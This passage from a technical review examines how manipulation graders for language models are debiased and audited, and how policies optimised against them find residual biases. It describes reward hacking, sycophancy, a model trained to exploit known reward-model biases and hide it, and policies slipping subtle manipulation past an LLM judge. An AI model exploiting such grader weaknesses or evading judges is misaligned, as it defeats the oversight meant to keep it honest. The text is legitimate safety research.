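The main recent test is by Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. They compare BCT with a method that makes the model follow the cue no more often than chance would suggest, but leaves the rest of its answer free. The model answers each question 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it. Let p be the share of answers with the cue that pick the suggested option, and q the share without it. Each answer to the question with the cue then earns the reward

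r = −(p − q)(T − p),

where T is 1 if the answer picked the suggested option and 0 if it did not. If the model picks that option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, an answer that picks it earns −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and any other answer earns 0.35 × 0.40 = +0.14. Reinforcement learning with these rewards moves p towards q. The rewards shrink to zero as the two meet, and if p falls below q they change sign. The method therefore has a built-in limit that stops the model from avoiding the suggested option too often.

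The researchers trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B, on one cue. The cue was an argument for a wrong option that the user claimed to have read. They tested both models on this cue and five others: a suggested answer, an irrelevant fact, black squares, wrongly answered examples and a wrong answer already given in the model's name. The table shows the change in the share of questions on which adding the cue switched the model to the suggested option.

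| Model | Method | Trained cue | Average of the five untrained cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BCT | Fell | Fell |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rate matching | Fell, but less | Fell about as much |
| GPT OSS 20B | BCT | Fell | No clear change |
| GPT OSS 20B | Rate matching | Fell, but less | Fell |

BCT failed to transfer on GPT OSS mainly because one bias grew. After training, the model was significantly more likely to defend a wrong answer that the researchers had placed in its own earlier turn. This was the only test cue with more than one turn of conversation. BCT was the better method on the trained cue for both models, so a developer who tested only that cue would have picked the method that transferred worse on GPT OSS.

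The results cover two fairly small models and one kind of task. The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set on which the untrained models got 11% and 13% right without a cue. A model that is mostly guessing will sometimes switch to the suggested option by chance, which makes the effect of the cue harder to measure. Imran and colleagues think the questions' difficulty may also explain why BCT helped less in their experiments than in those of Chua and colleagues.

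In their experiments, Imran and colleagues always used the question without the cue to set the target, but rate matching can also use the average over all versions, which would suit conclusion-swapped pairs. Suppose a grader calls the plain argument for electric buses manipulative in 20% of its judgements and the plain argument against them in 35%. Neither argument is the neutral version, so developers could reward the grader for moving both rates towards 27.5%. Imran and colleagues also describe an extension to numerical scores, which would match how often the grader gives each score, but they tested neither this extension nor the average target.

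### Following a cue without mentioning it

The two methods differed most in what the models wrote about the cue. Imran and colleagues counted how often responses mentioned the cue at all, using only questions where adding it had switched the answer to the suggested option. After BCT, both models mentioned the trained cue much less often when they followed it, and the same was true on average for the untrained cues. Training on questions without cues did not have this effect, so the consistency training itself caused the drop.

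This is because the BCT loss trains the model to reproduce, word for word, an answer it wrote before the cue was added. That answer cannot mention the cue, so training makes any mention less likely, whether or not the cue affects the choice. The rate-matching loss depends only on which option the model picks. Rate matching did not significantly reduce mentions of any untrained cue, although GPT OSS mentioned the trained cue less often.

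Even without this training, LLM judges often don't mention such influences in their explanations. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that two judges were more likely to choose an answer labelled "New", but their explanations usually cited the quality of the content and rarely the label. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that closed models such as Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini were less likely than open-weight models to mention the cues they used, but no less biased.

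Consistency training could remove a useful warning from a manipulation grader that explains its scores. Suppose the grader gives the plain argument for electric buses 0.20 and the ornate one 0.30, explaining that the florid style seems designed to sweep readers along. A reviewer can spot the bias from that explanation. The plain argument's explanation mentions only fuel savings and cleaner air, and developers train the grader to give the ornate argument that same explanation and score. Afterwards the ornate argument might still score 0.27, but with an explanation that no longer mentions style. Anyone who checks only the explanations would conclude that the bias had gone, but comparing the scores of the two versions would still reveal a gap of 0.07 if the plain one stayed at 0.20.

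A safer design is to train only on the score, not on the explanation. Zhou and colleagues' reinforcement learning stage comes close, since it rewards only the verdict and the format. Imran and colleagues warn that training on outcomes can still change the reasoning indirectly.

### When the model is already wrong without the cue

Consistency training assumes that the answer without the cue is a good one to copy. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it is not. They used 108 "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so that they can study it. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and one of four faults:

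- Reward hacking, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.
- Emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on something narrow, such as risky financial advice.
- A spurious correlation, in which the model rates restaurant reviews partly by whether they mention the ambiance.
- Sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

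In five of the seven methods tested, the model produces its own training answers, for example by choosing the draft it is most confident in, revising a draft or scoring its own work. The other two are BCT and activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the model's internal activations, rather than its words, with and without the cue. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the fault became less common, so 50% means no systematic effect.

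| Fault | All methods | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63 | 95 | 100 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72 | 95 | 95 |
| Spurious correlation | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| Sycophancy | 25 | 35 | 10 |

The training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but made sycophancy worse. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary from one answer to the next and strengthens stable ones. The sycophantic models nearly always produced the same pattern of validation and praise, while the reward-hacking models used many different tricks. Part of the improvement did not come from consistency, because training models on a single answer of their own to each prompt also reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, without making sycophancy worse.

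Earlier work had found that BCT and ACT reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. The earlier experiments used ordinary models, whose answers were mostly sound without the cue, while the sycophantic models were often sycophantic even without it. In their comparison of Llama models, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in versions without instruction training and hardly changed in versions with it. This is mildly reassuring, because developers usually build graders from instruction-trained models.

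The spurious correlation is the fault most like a grader's bias, because the model is scoring a text and responding to an irrelevant feature of it. The results of training with BCT and ACT went in opposite directions on this fault, and with 20 runs each, neither is clearly different from chance.

Consistency training could spread a manipulation grader's errors on plain texts to ornate ones. Suppose the grader detects guilt trips in ornate prose, scoring them 0.60, but misses them in plain prose, scoring them 0.25. If developers treat the plain version as the reference, training will pull the ornate score down to 0.25. This closes the gap, but the grader now misses the guilt trip in both styles. To catch this, developers need to test the grader on contrast pairs for guilt trips in plain prose before using plain texts as the reference.

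## What a policy finds when it is optimised against the trained grader

Once training has shrunk a grader's score gaps, developers can put its score back into the manipulation penalty and train a policy against it. The policy then learns the easiest remaining ways to lower the score. Some make its arguments more honest, while others use cues that the training pairs never covered. The grader's residual exploitability is how far the policy can raise its reward through such cues without becoming more honest.

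### How the reward changes what the policy writes

Developers usually start from a model that already writes well, the reference policy, and charge the new policy for moving away from it. The charge is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, which is zero when they match. The policy with the highest reward after this charge is the KL-regularised optimum:

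π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". For each text y, the formula multiplies the probability that the reference policy would write y by exp(R(y)/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When β is small, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy is weak, so differences in reward have a larger effect on the probabilities.

If the plain and ornate arguments for electric buses persuade readers equally well, then with a penalty weight of 1 and β = 0.1, their score gap of 0.10 multiplies the odds of plain prose over ornate by e, or about 2.7. If retraining cuts the gap to 0.01, the factor drops to 1.1. But if the grader also scores hedged arguments 0.10 lower than confident ones, and no training pair varied hedging, the factor for hedging is still 2.7 after retraining. Halving β squares the retrained factors, to 1.2 for ornateness and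 7.4 for hedging.

The formula also explains how a policy comes to write texts that nobody tested. Suppose the reference policy writes one argument in a thousand as a list of questions and answers, and this form earns 0.7 more reward than anything else. With β = 0.1, its weight grows about 1,100 times, and it makes up roughly half of what the optimised policy writes (the policy-induced distribution). A set of test pairs based on typical arguments (the audit distribution) would contain almost none of these texts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states more generally that a reward model that predicts well on one distribution of answers is not guaranteed to predict well on the distribution that optimisation creates.

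The formula describes what optimisation pushes a policy towards. Real training stops short of the optimum, and a policy may never produce a rare form at all.

### Two cues, one of them paired

A small model shows what can happen when pairs remove only one of two biases. Suppose a plain style and hedging phrases such as "on balance" both lower the manipulation score, although neither makes an argument more honest. Across the reference policy's arguments, each cue follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each extra standard deviation of plainness adds c₁ to the reward, and each extra standard deviation of hedging adds c₂. If the correlation between the cues is ρ, the optimum keeps the shape of the curves and shifts their means:

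drift in plainness = (c₁ + ρc₂)/β

drift in hedging = (ρc₁ + c₂)/β

KL = (c₁² + 2ρc₁c₂ + c₂²)/(2β²)

Both weights start at 1, and β is 1. Developers then train the grader on style-swapped pairs until c₁ is zero, but no pair varies hedging.

| Correlation | Grader | β | Drift in plainness | Drift in hedging | KL | Reward gained from cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Before pairs | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
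| −0.5 | After pairs | 1 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| +0.5 | Before pairs | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| +0.5 | After pairs, same β | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| +0.5 | After pairs, same KL | 0.58 | 0.87 | 1.73 | 1.5 | 1.73 |

Plain arguments tend to hedge less (a correlation of −0.5), so the original policy could not have much of both. Removing the reward for plainness lets the policy hedge more. Although a style audit would show complete success, the drift in hedging rises from 0.5 to 1.0 at the same KL of 0.5, and the policy gets as much reward from hedging alone as it used to get from both cues.

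With a correlation of +0.5, the cues reinforce each other, and the effect on hedging depends on what the developers hold constant. At the same β, training on the other cue reduces the drift in hedging from 1.5 to 1.0, but the policy also moves less overall. If the developers lower β until the policy moves as far as before, hedging drifts by about 1.73, more than the original 1.5. Even then, the total reward from irrelevant cues is well below the original 3.0.

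*Reward Bias Substitution*, by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, analyses a Gaussian model of this kind with a third feature for true quality, which in the bus example would be honesty. If plain arguments tend to be more honest, with a correlation of 0.3, the biased reward for plainness was raising honesty by 0.3 standard deviations as a side effect, and the style pairs remove that gain. If ornate arguments tend to be more honest, the same pairs raise honesty.

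Lamparth and colleagues classify the possible results by whether quality rises and whether another irrelevant cue shifts. They call the result bias substitution when another cue shifts and quality does not rise, and overcorrection when quality falls and no other cue shifts. In contaminated success, quality rises but the policy also relies on a new cue, so the result is easy to mistake for a clean success. The same correction to the same reward can produce any of these results, depending on which features occur together in the reference policy's writing. From this they prove that no audit on fixed texts can always tell the results apart.

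### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues also looked for bias substitution in a real training run. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, for 600 steps with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). In GRPO, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was the score from a strong public reward model, minus 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (words or word fragments) in the answer. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

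They then tested the policies on things the penalty did not target. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. TriviaQA asks open factual questions, and the policy also stated how likely each of its answers was to be right. The discrimination row shows how well this confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last row measures sycophancy as the share of correct answers that the policy replaced with wrong ones when a user pushed back.

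| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Discrimination | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty reduced length as intended, from 204 to 170 tokens, but confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and TriviaQA accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Confidence and accuracy barely changed in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused these changes. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

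The fall in accuracy is the more serious result, though the four seeds varied widely (the 95% interval at the highest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52). It also accounts for most of the rise in overconfidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, with 0.15 from lost accuracy and 0.04 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the shift to shorter answers having less room for hedging, and to reward models tending to favour answers that sound confident. That is plausible, but the run doesn't show that this reward model gave higher scores to confident answers. The penalty may instead have damaged how the policy answers open questions. The steady MMLU score is evidence against general damage, but not against this narrower kind.

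They also found that cues can be correlated. They examined 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the author were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery. It did not visibly do so in the GRPO runs, which used a different measure of sycophancy, so a link between two cues makes substitution possible but not certain.

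For a manipulation grader, a comparable result would be a style correction that leads the policy to sound more certain of weaker claims. The finding may not carry over, because the researchers subtracted a fixed penalty for length, whereas swapped pairs would train the grader itself to ignore a cue.

### Corrections that fail when the reward model picks the best answer

Best-of-N selection, the method used earlier to test Crome, applies optimisation pressure without training the policy, and even a tiny difference in score can decide which answer is selected. Lamparth and colleagues used it on five reward models to retest two published methods for removing length bias.

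One method fits a smooth curve that predicts reward from length and subtracts the prediction. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now preferred shorter ones, and for three of them this bias was larger than the original one, whichever direction that had been. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the same correction left all five models preferring longer answers, and the four strongest had a larger bias than before.

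Pooling across topics can hide a bias. Suppose arguments about buses are long and generally score low for manipulation, while arguments about libraries are short and score high, but within each topic the grader gives longer arguments higher scores. The two patterns can cancel in the pooled figure. When a policy is asked to write about buses, its arguments are compared only with other arguments about buses, so the full bias applies.

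The effect on quality was mixed. Length-adjusted AlpacaEval results fell below the uncorrected baseline in two cases and rose above it in two others, and maths accuracy dropped by 3.6 percentage points in one case. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure other cues in this test, so the declines could be due to overcorrection rather than substitution.

Swapped pairs have an advantage here because each score gap compares two texts on the same topic. A penalty on the distance between bins of scores does this only if developers apply it topic by topic. Even with pairs, opposite biases on different topics could cancel out in an average of signed gaps.

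### A policy that knows its reward model's weaknesses

The policies in these experiments had no information about the reward beyond the scores. A more capable policy might have read about the grader. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built such a model at Anthropic to test methods for finding hidden goals.

Researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, or Python code higher if its variable names are unidiomatic. They then trained a model on synthetic articles, memos and abstracts that described these biases as real discoveries. This step alone hardly changed the model's behaviour. Next they trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward. They removed any examples where the other five could apply.

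The training evidently taught the model something more general than 47 habits. The finished model also exploited the five held-out biases, much more often than before this training, and it picked up new ones from its prompt. In one test, the prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favour answers with code blocks. When asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model put part of its answer in an unnecessary code block.

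Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The model again exploited held-out biases more after they trained it on comparisons of high- and low-reward answers. Training it only to imitate high-reward answers generalised less well. They also found a feature inside the model that became active across several unrelated exploits, such as needless decimal places and film recommendations, which suggests that these exploits share a mechanism.

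If a policy of this kind were trained against a grader with some biases removed, it could exploit the remaining ones because it already knew about them, without having to discover them by trial and error. But the set-up is contrived. The documents stated each bias outright, the training deliberately rewarded nearly all of the biases at the same time, and part of it taught the model to conceal what it was doing. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour may come from much more diffuse influences. The experiment shows that a language model can learn the general strategy, but not how often ordinary training produces it.

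### When an LLM judge screens for manipulation

Williams and colleagues provide the closest look at an LLM judge used to counter manipulation during training. They trained the policy, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, on simulated users' ratings of its replies. There were four kinds of task, including the ticket-booking task, in which the filtered policy talked users out of booking instead of lying to them. In the others, users sought support for a harmful habit, asked whether to try something harmful, or raised a political question.

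The judge, GPT-4o-mini, could veto a conversation before the policy trained on it. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer set of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that turned vetoed conversations into negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and combining the last two did not give the sum of their advantages.

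The filters failed in two ways. In the booking and harmful-advice tasks, the judge often missed the subtler manipulation. In the conversations about habits and politics, it caught most of the harmful replies, yet the policy still became consistently harmful by learning from borderline replies that had passed. A manipulation penalty might do better on the second problem, because it deducts a little even for a mild tactic, whereas a filter treats everything below its cut-off as equally acceptable. The penalty would still fail whenever a tactic gained more reward than the penalty removed, and it could not be applied to manipulation that the judge misses.

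Harm could also be hard to detect after training. When only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the policy learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change. Mixing safety examples into training barely reduced harm in conversations about habits but improved the test results.

These experiments show that a policy can get past a judge by using manipulation the judge does not detect. Even a judge with no bias towards a style or a side would face this problem, and closing score gaps between honest arguments does not address it. The experiments did not measure whether the judge had such a bias.

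### Choosing the conclusion

Style, length and hedging are rhetorical cues, which a policy can change while arguing for the same position. A conclusion cue is the position itself, so its effect under optimisation, unlike that of rhetorical cues, depends on whether the policy is free to choose which position to argue.

Suppose the prompt asks for an argument against electric buses, and the grader adds 0.15 to the manipulation score of every such argument. All the answers lose the same amount of reward. This constant cancels when the optimal policy's probabilities are normalised, so the bias has no effect on what the policy writes. The bias does affect the policy if it can soften its case, for instance by conceding so much that the grader no longer scores the text as an argument against the buses.

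Suppose the prompt asks only for a persuasive article about the bus plan. If the reference policy takes each side half the time and both sides persuade equally well, the share of articles arguing for the plan becomes σ(λg/β), where g is the score gap between the sides and λ is the weight of the manipulation penalty.

| Score gap between the sides | Share for the plan, λ/β = 10 | Share for the plan, λ/β = 50 |
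|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 82% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 62% | 92% |
| 0.01 | 52% | 62% |

A tester might well accept a gap of 0.05, but under strong optimisation it produces a policy that almost always supports the plan. No single article has to contain anything manipulative, so a reader would have to see many of them to notice that they almost never argue for the other side.

Matched pairs on other topics do little to prevent this. Ornate prose looks much the same in arguments about buses and libraries, so a grader that learns to ignore it on one topic has a reasonable chance of ignoring it on the other. But sides are specific to a question, so a grader can score both sides of the bus debate equally and still favour one side on rent control. If the bias came from a single broad association, such as one between opposing public spending and being manipulative, then pairs on buses might also help with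 libraries. The evidence that training carries over to new topics comes from cues such as confident wording, and nobody seems to have tested whether the same happens with positions.

There is also no direct evidence that policies drift towards conclusions a manipulation grader treats leniently, but there are related findings. In Williams and colleagues' political task, the policy inferred users' views from their questions and learned to agree strongly with those views, however extreme. The simulated user was the rater, so the policy was changing its position to suit its rater. In the study by Gaebler and colleagues, job recommendations became more stereotyped as the reward models' training labels did, so bias in the reward again changed what a policy recommended.

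A policy can also avoid taking a side. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning policy whose reward depended on surface features of its answers. The policy scored better on those features while its accuracy fell on 84 held-out cases, and it drifted towards non-committal answers. The paper proves that such answers are optimal when the reward depends only on surface features and does not penalise abstaining. A manipulation penalty could create a similar incentive, because a text that recommends nothing contains little for a grader to penalise. The effect depends on the rest of the reward, since such a text will score poorly if the reward measures how far readers change their minds but may score well if it measures how satisfied they are.

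### Cases in which the gains survived

These results do not show that substitution is inevitable. The GRPO runs without a length penalty are a mild counter-example, because 600 steps of training against a good reward model did not visibly worsen accuracy, confidence or sycophancy. Crome also kept its lead over an ordinary reward model as the number of answers to choose from grew from 4 to 32.

The other length correction that Lamparth and colleagues retested, which works on the reward model's internal representation of the bias, still improved results on four of the five reward models. They also discuss a 2023 experiment by Lingfeng Shen and colleagues, who trained a reward model further on contrasting instructions. Its accuracy on preference tests changed by at most one percentage point, but people found the resulting policy's answers useful 57.8% of the time, up from 50.9%, so the standard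 test understated the benefit. In a survey of 30 published corrections, Lamparth and colleagues count twelve that improved the quality of an optimised policy's answers without any reported decline. Those improvements are still worth having, although none of the twelve tracked enough other cues to rule out a contaminated success.

A correction may also last longer if it changes with the policy. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that most defences either require developers to know the cue in advance or are one-off repairs. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried an alternative on counselling replies and short stories. Every five steps, a language model read a sample of the policy's answers with their scores and could add a penalty for one habit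 that the reward model seemed to favour. A second model checked every answer for the penalised habits.

Without these penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while quality first improved and then declined. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. On MindEval, a benchmark of counselling conversations, the policy's score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37 without the penalties, compared with a peak of 3.92 and a final score of 3.80 with them. The model that proposed the penalties also graded the benchmark, which could have biased the scores in the method's favour, but the policy trained with penalties still finished higher when a different model did the grading (4.06 against 3.54).

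### Has anyone run the whole sequence?

No published study appears to have completed all four steps in sequence: auditing a manipulation grader on matched argument pairs, training it on such pairs, optimising a policy against it, and measuring both the honesty of the policy's arguments and the cues the policy has come to rely on. Wei and colleagues optimised a policy against a judge of manipulative strategies, but they did not test the judge with swapped pairs or retrain it, and they do not claim that their list of strategies is complete.

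Baldo and colleagues' work is the closest, though it used counselling replies instead of arguments. After the first round of training, they had a list of 20 habits that the policy had exploited. They paired replies that showed at least one of these habits with habit-free, well-scored replies to the same prompt, and labelled the habit-free reply as better. They added these pairs, about 15,000 in total, to the roughly 30,000 examples used to train the original reward model. They then trained a new reward model on the combined data and optimised a new policy against it.

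The new policy's quality again rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing, but the biases it exploited were mostly different from the earlier ones. The retraining seems to have reduced the biases it targeted but left others that the policy could exploit. Some of the difference could be chance, since two runs against the same reward model would probably not exploit exactly the same biases either. The reward model's accuracy on its own test set was 78.48% before the retraining and 78.61% after, so it gave no indication of any of this.

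The pairs in this experiment differ from the ones a manipulation grader would need. Each habit appeared only in the losing reply, which risks overcorrection, and the two replies in a pair could differ in many other ways. Tied pairs that isolate a single cue might give the policy less to exploit. The experiment also did not measure score gaps on matched pairs, so it is unclear whether the grader had completely lost its old biases by the time the policy found new ones.

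## Why an audit used as a training target says less about bias

Training a grader on swapped pairs makes a later audit with such pairs weaker evidence about its bias. The score gaps will nearly always be smaller, because the training is designed to reduce them. But the grader may have learned the audited pairs without learning to ignore the cue, or the developers may have tried many graders and kept one that scored well by luck. The policy may also later write arguments that look nothing like the audited ones.

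### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives the example of colonial Hanoi, where officials paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

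*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In each, people pursue a goal by acting on a measure of it. Here the goal is a grader without exploitable biases, and the measure is the grader's audit result.

- **Regressional:** The measure contains noise, so choosing the highest value also selects for luck. This applies when developers keep the best-scoring of several graders.
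- **Extremal:** Optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. This applies to the unusual arguments that an optimised policy may write. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between this variant and the regressional one to that between extrapolation and interpolation, and warns that the change can be abrupt.
- **Causal:** Someone intervenes on the measure, or on something that affects both measure and goal, and so breaks the link between them. This applies to training on the audited pairs.
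- **Adversarial:** Another agent with different goals exploits the measure, as the rat catchers did. An ordinary grader has no goals of its own, so this variant fits the audit least well. It fits a policy that knows its grader's weaknesses, like the one that Marks and colleagues built.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants of Goodhart's law often occur together. This happens when a policy is trained under a manipulation penalty, because the policy responds to the incentive and also moves toward outputs unlike those the grader was trained on.

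### Training on the audited pairs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unbiased grader passes an audit with probability 0.95 and a biased one with probability 0.10. A pass is then 9.5 times as likely from an unbiased grader as from a biased one. This likelihood ratio measures how strongly a pass should change a developer's mind. If training on the audit's pairs raises the biased grader's chance of passing to 0.90, the ratio falls to about 1.06. The table assumes that the developer initially thinks the grader is equally likely to be biased or unbiased.

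| | Before training on the pairs | After training on the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 9.5 | 1.06 |
| Probability of no bias after a pass | 90% | 51% |
| Probability of no bias after a fail | 5% | 33% |

After training, a fail still halves the odds that the grader is unbiased, but a pass is only very weak evidence that it is unbiased. The training may still have worked. If the developer has other reasons to think that it removes the bias in 80% of cases, a pass raises the probability that the grader is unbiased only from 80% to 81%, so nearly all the confidence comes from what the developer already knew about the training method.

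A figure of 0.90 may be realistic. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained image and language classifiers directly on their test data as a sanity check, and every design reached between 98.9% and 100% accuracy. A language model could presumably memorise a few hundred argument pairs too, though a short round of training might not be enough.

Memorisation is only part of the problem. Training on an audit can also remove the indirect evidence it provides about cues it never tested. Suppose half of all graders learned from careless annotators and became biased about both style and hedging, while the other half learned from careful annotators and have neither bias. Before any correction, a grader that passes a style audit almost certainly had careful annotators, so it probably has no hedging bias either. Developers then train every grader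 on style-swapped pairs until it ignores style. All the graders now pass, but half still have the hedging bias, so the style result is accurate but no longer provides any information about hedging. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

Published work often uses the same measure for training and testing. For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues measured and trained on the same five features, though with different examples. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) goes further. Its method, as Lamparth and colleagues describe it in *Reward Bias Substitution*, reweights a reward model's training data by each example's estimated effect on RM-Bench, retrains the model, and then scores it on the same benchmark. Accuracy on the benchmark's easy questions about when to answer and when to refuse fell by 44 percentage points. So a benchmark that guides training can still reveal damage, at least in parts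 that the training failed to improve.

### Choosing the best of many graders

Developers can also weaken an audit without training on it. Say that a pair flips if swapping the style or side changes the grader's verdict between honest and manipulative. Suppose developers build 50 graders with different settings, and each one's true flip rate is 10%. In an audit of 400 pairs, the measured rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of

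√(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points. The lowest of 50 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard deviations below the mean. The best grader therefore appears to flip on about 6.6% of pairs, which is 3.4 points better than its true rate.

This error grows slowly with the number of graders, from 3.4 points with 50 to about 4.9 with 1,000. It shrinks if the graders make similar mistakes, which they probably will if they share a base model and most of their training data. If the chance errors in their audit scores are correlated at 0.75, the error with 50 graders falls to 1.7 points. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers such similarity as one reason heavy reuse of test sets has done little visible harm.

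Selection can still be worthwhile, because real graders differ. If their true flip rates also vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best-scoring of the 50 graders appears 4.8 points better than average, and about half of that lead is real. The developers get a better grader but overestimate how good it is.

Fregonara and colleagues measured the exaggeration. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, choosing the best of 30 settings by accuracy on either the test set or separate validation data. In the three benchmarks they report most fully, the average advantage of choosing by test accuracy was smaller than the normal variation between runs for 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the two methods gave the same test accuracy in 48.3% of runs, nearly always because they picked the same settings. The models' rankings hardly changed,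 provided all the models were tuned in the same way.

The amount of information involved helps explain the large contrast with near-perfect accuracy after direct training. Choosing one of 50 graders can transfer at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, from the audit to the grader, while training gives the grader the text and label of every pair. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Arora and Zhang that formalises this idea. They estimate overfitting by how much information it takes to describe a model to a referee who knows the field but nothing that could have leaked from the test.

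### When the policy writes different arguments

Even if the grader has lost its style bias on every kind of text in the audit, it may still be biased on the texts it scores during training, because optimisation changes what the policy writes.

*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes a parallel problem in search engines. Researchers approve an LLM judge because it agrees with human assessors about existing search systems. Developers then build the same judge into new systems, which do improve by human standards. But the judge's rankings increasingly measure how closely each system matches the judge, and researchers approved it based only on the earlier systems.

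Lamparth and colleagues define the problem precisely by comparing the policy optimised against the original reward with the policy optimised against the corrected reward. Their full classification has six outcomes. They say a cue "shifts" if its average level changes.

| True quality | No other cue shifts | Another cue shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
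| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The experiment in which a length penalty made answers overconfident and less accurate falls in the bottom right cell.

The outcome can also depend on which texts the developers audited, since they use the audit to decide how much to correct. In one simulation, Lamparth and colleagues kept the reward and the starting policy fixed and changed only the average level of the targeted cue in the audited texts. With one set of texts, the correction lowered true quality by 0.10. With another, the estimated bias had the opposite sign, so the correction reversed direction and raised true quality by 0.14.

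### Four identical audits

They prove in Theorem 3.9 that an audit on fixed texts cannot always distinguish these outcomes. The proof uses four cases with identical audit results, and it translates easily to the bus arguments.

In a hypothetical example, every argument has a score for plainness, hedging and honesty. Only honesty matters, but the reward is the sum of all three scores. In the audited texts, the three features are uncorrelated, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correction removes plainness from the reward, leaving hedging plus honesty.

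The table compares four starting policies under the corrected reward, using β = 1. The policies differ only in how plainness correlates with the other two features in their writing. If the correlation between plainness and hedging is ρ, the correction changes the optimised policy's average hedging by −ρ/β, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The same formula applies to honesty.

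| Correlation of plainness with hedging | Correlation of plainness with honesty | Change in hedging | Change in honesty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit is identical in all four cases because the texts, their scores and their true honesty are identical. Neither more statistics nor a perfect record of which audited arguments are honest would help tell the cases apart, because that requires information about the starting policy, which the audit does not cover.

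The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between plainness and hedging in the middle two cases, which makes the policy hedge less after the correction. Lamparth and colleagues count a shift in either direction as substitution, but few people would describe less hedging that way. The table reverses the sign, which gives a more intuitive result without affecting the argument.

Audits can still detect a grader's remaining biases, and the theorem doesn't imply otherwise. For example, a set of pairs that varied hedging would show in all four cases that the reward still favours hedging. However, the audit cannot show whether removing the reward for plainness made the policy's arguments more or less honest.

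### What the theorem assumes

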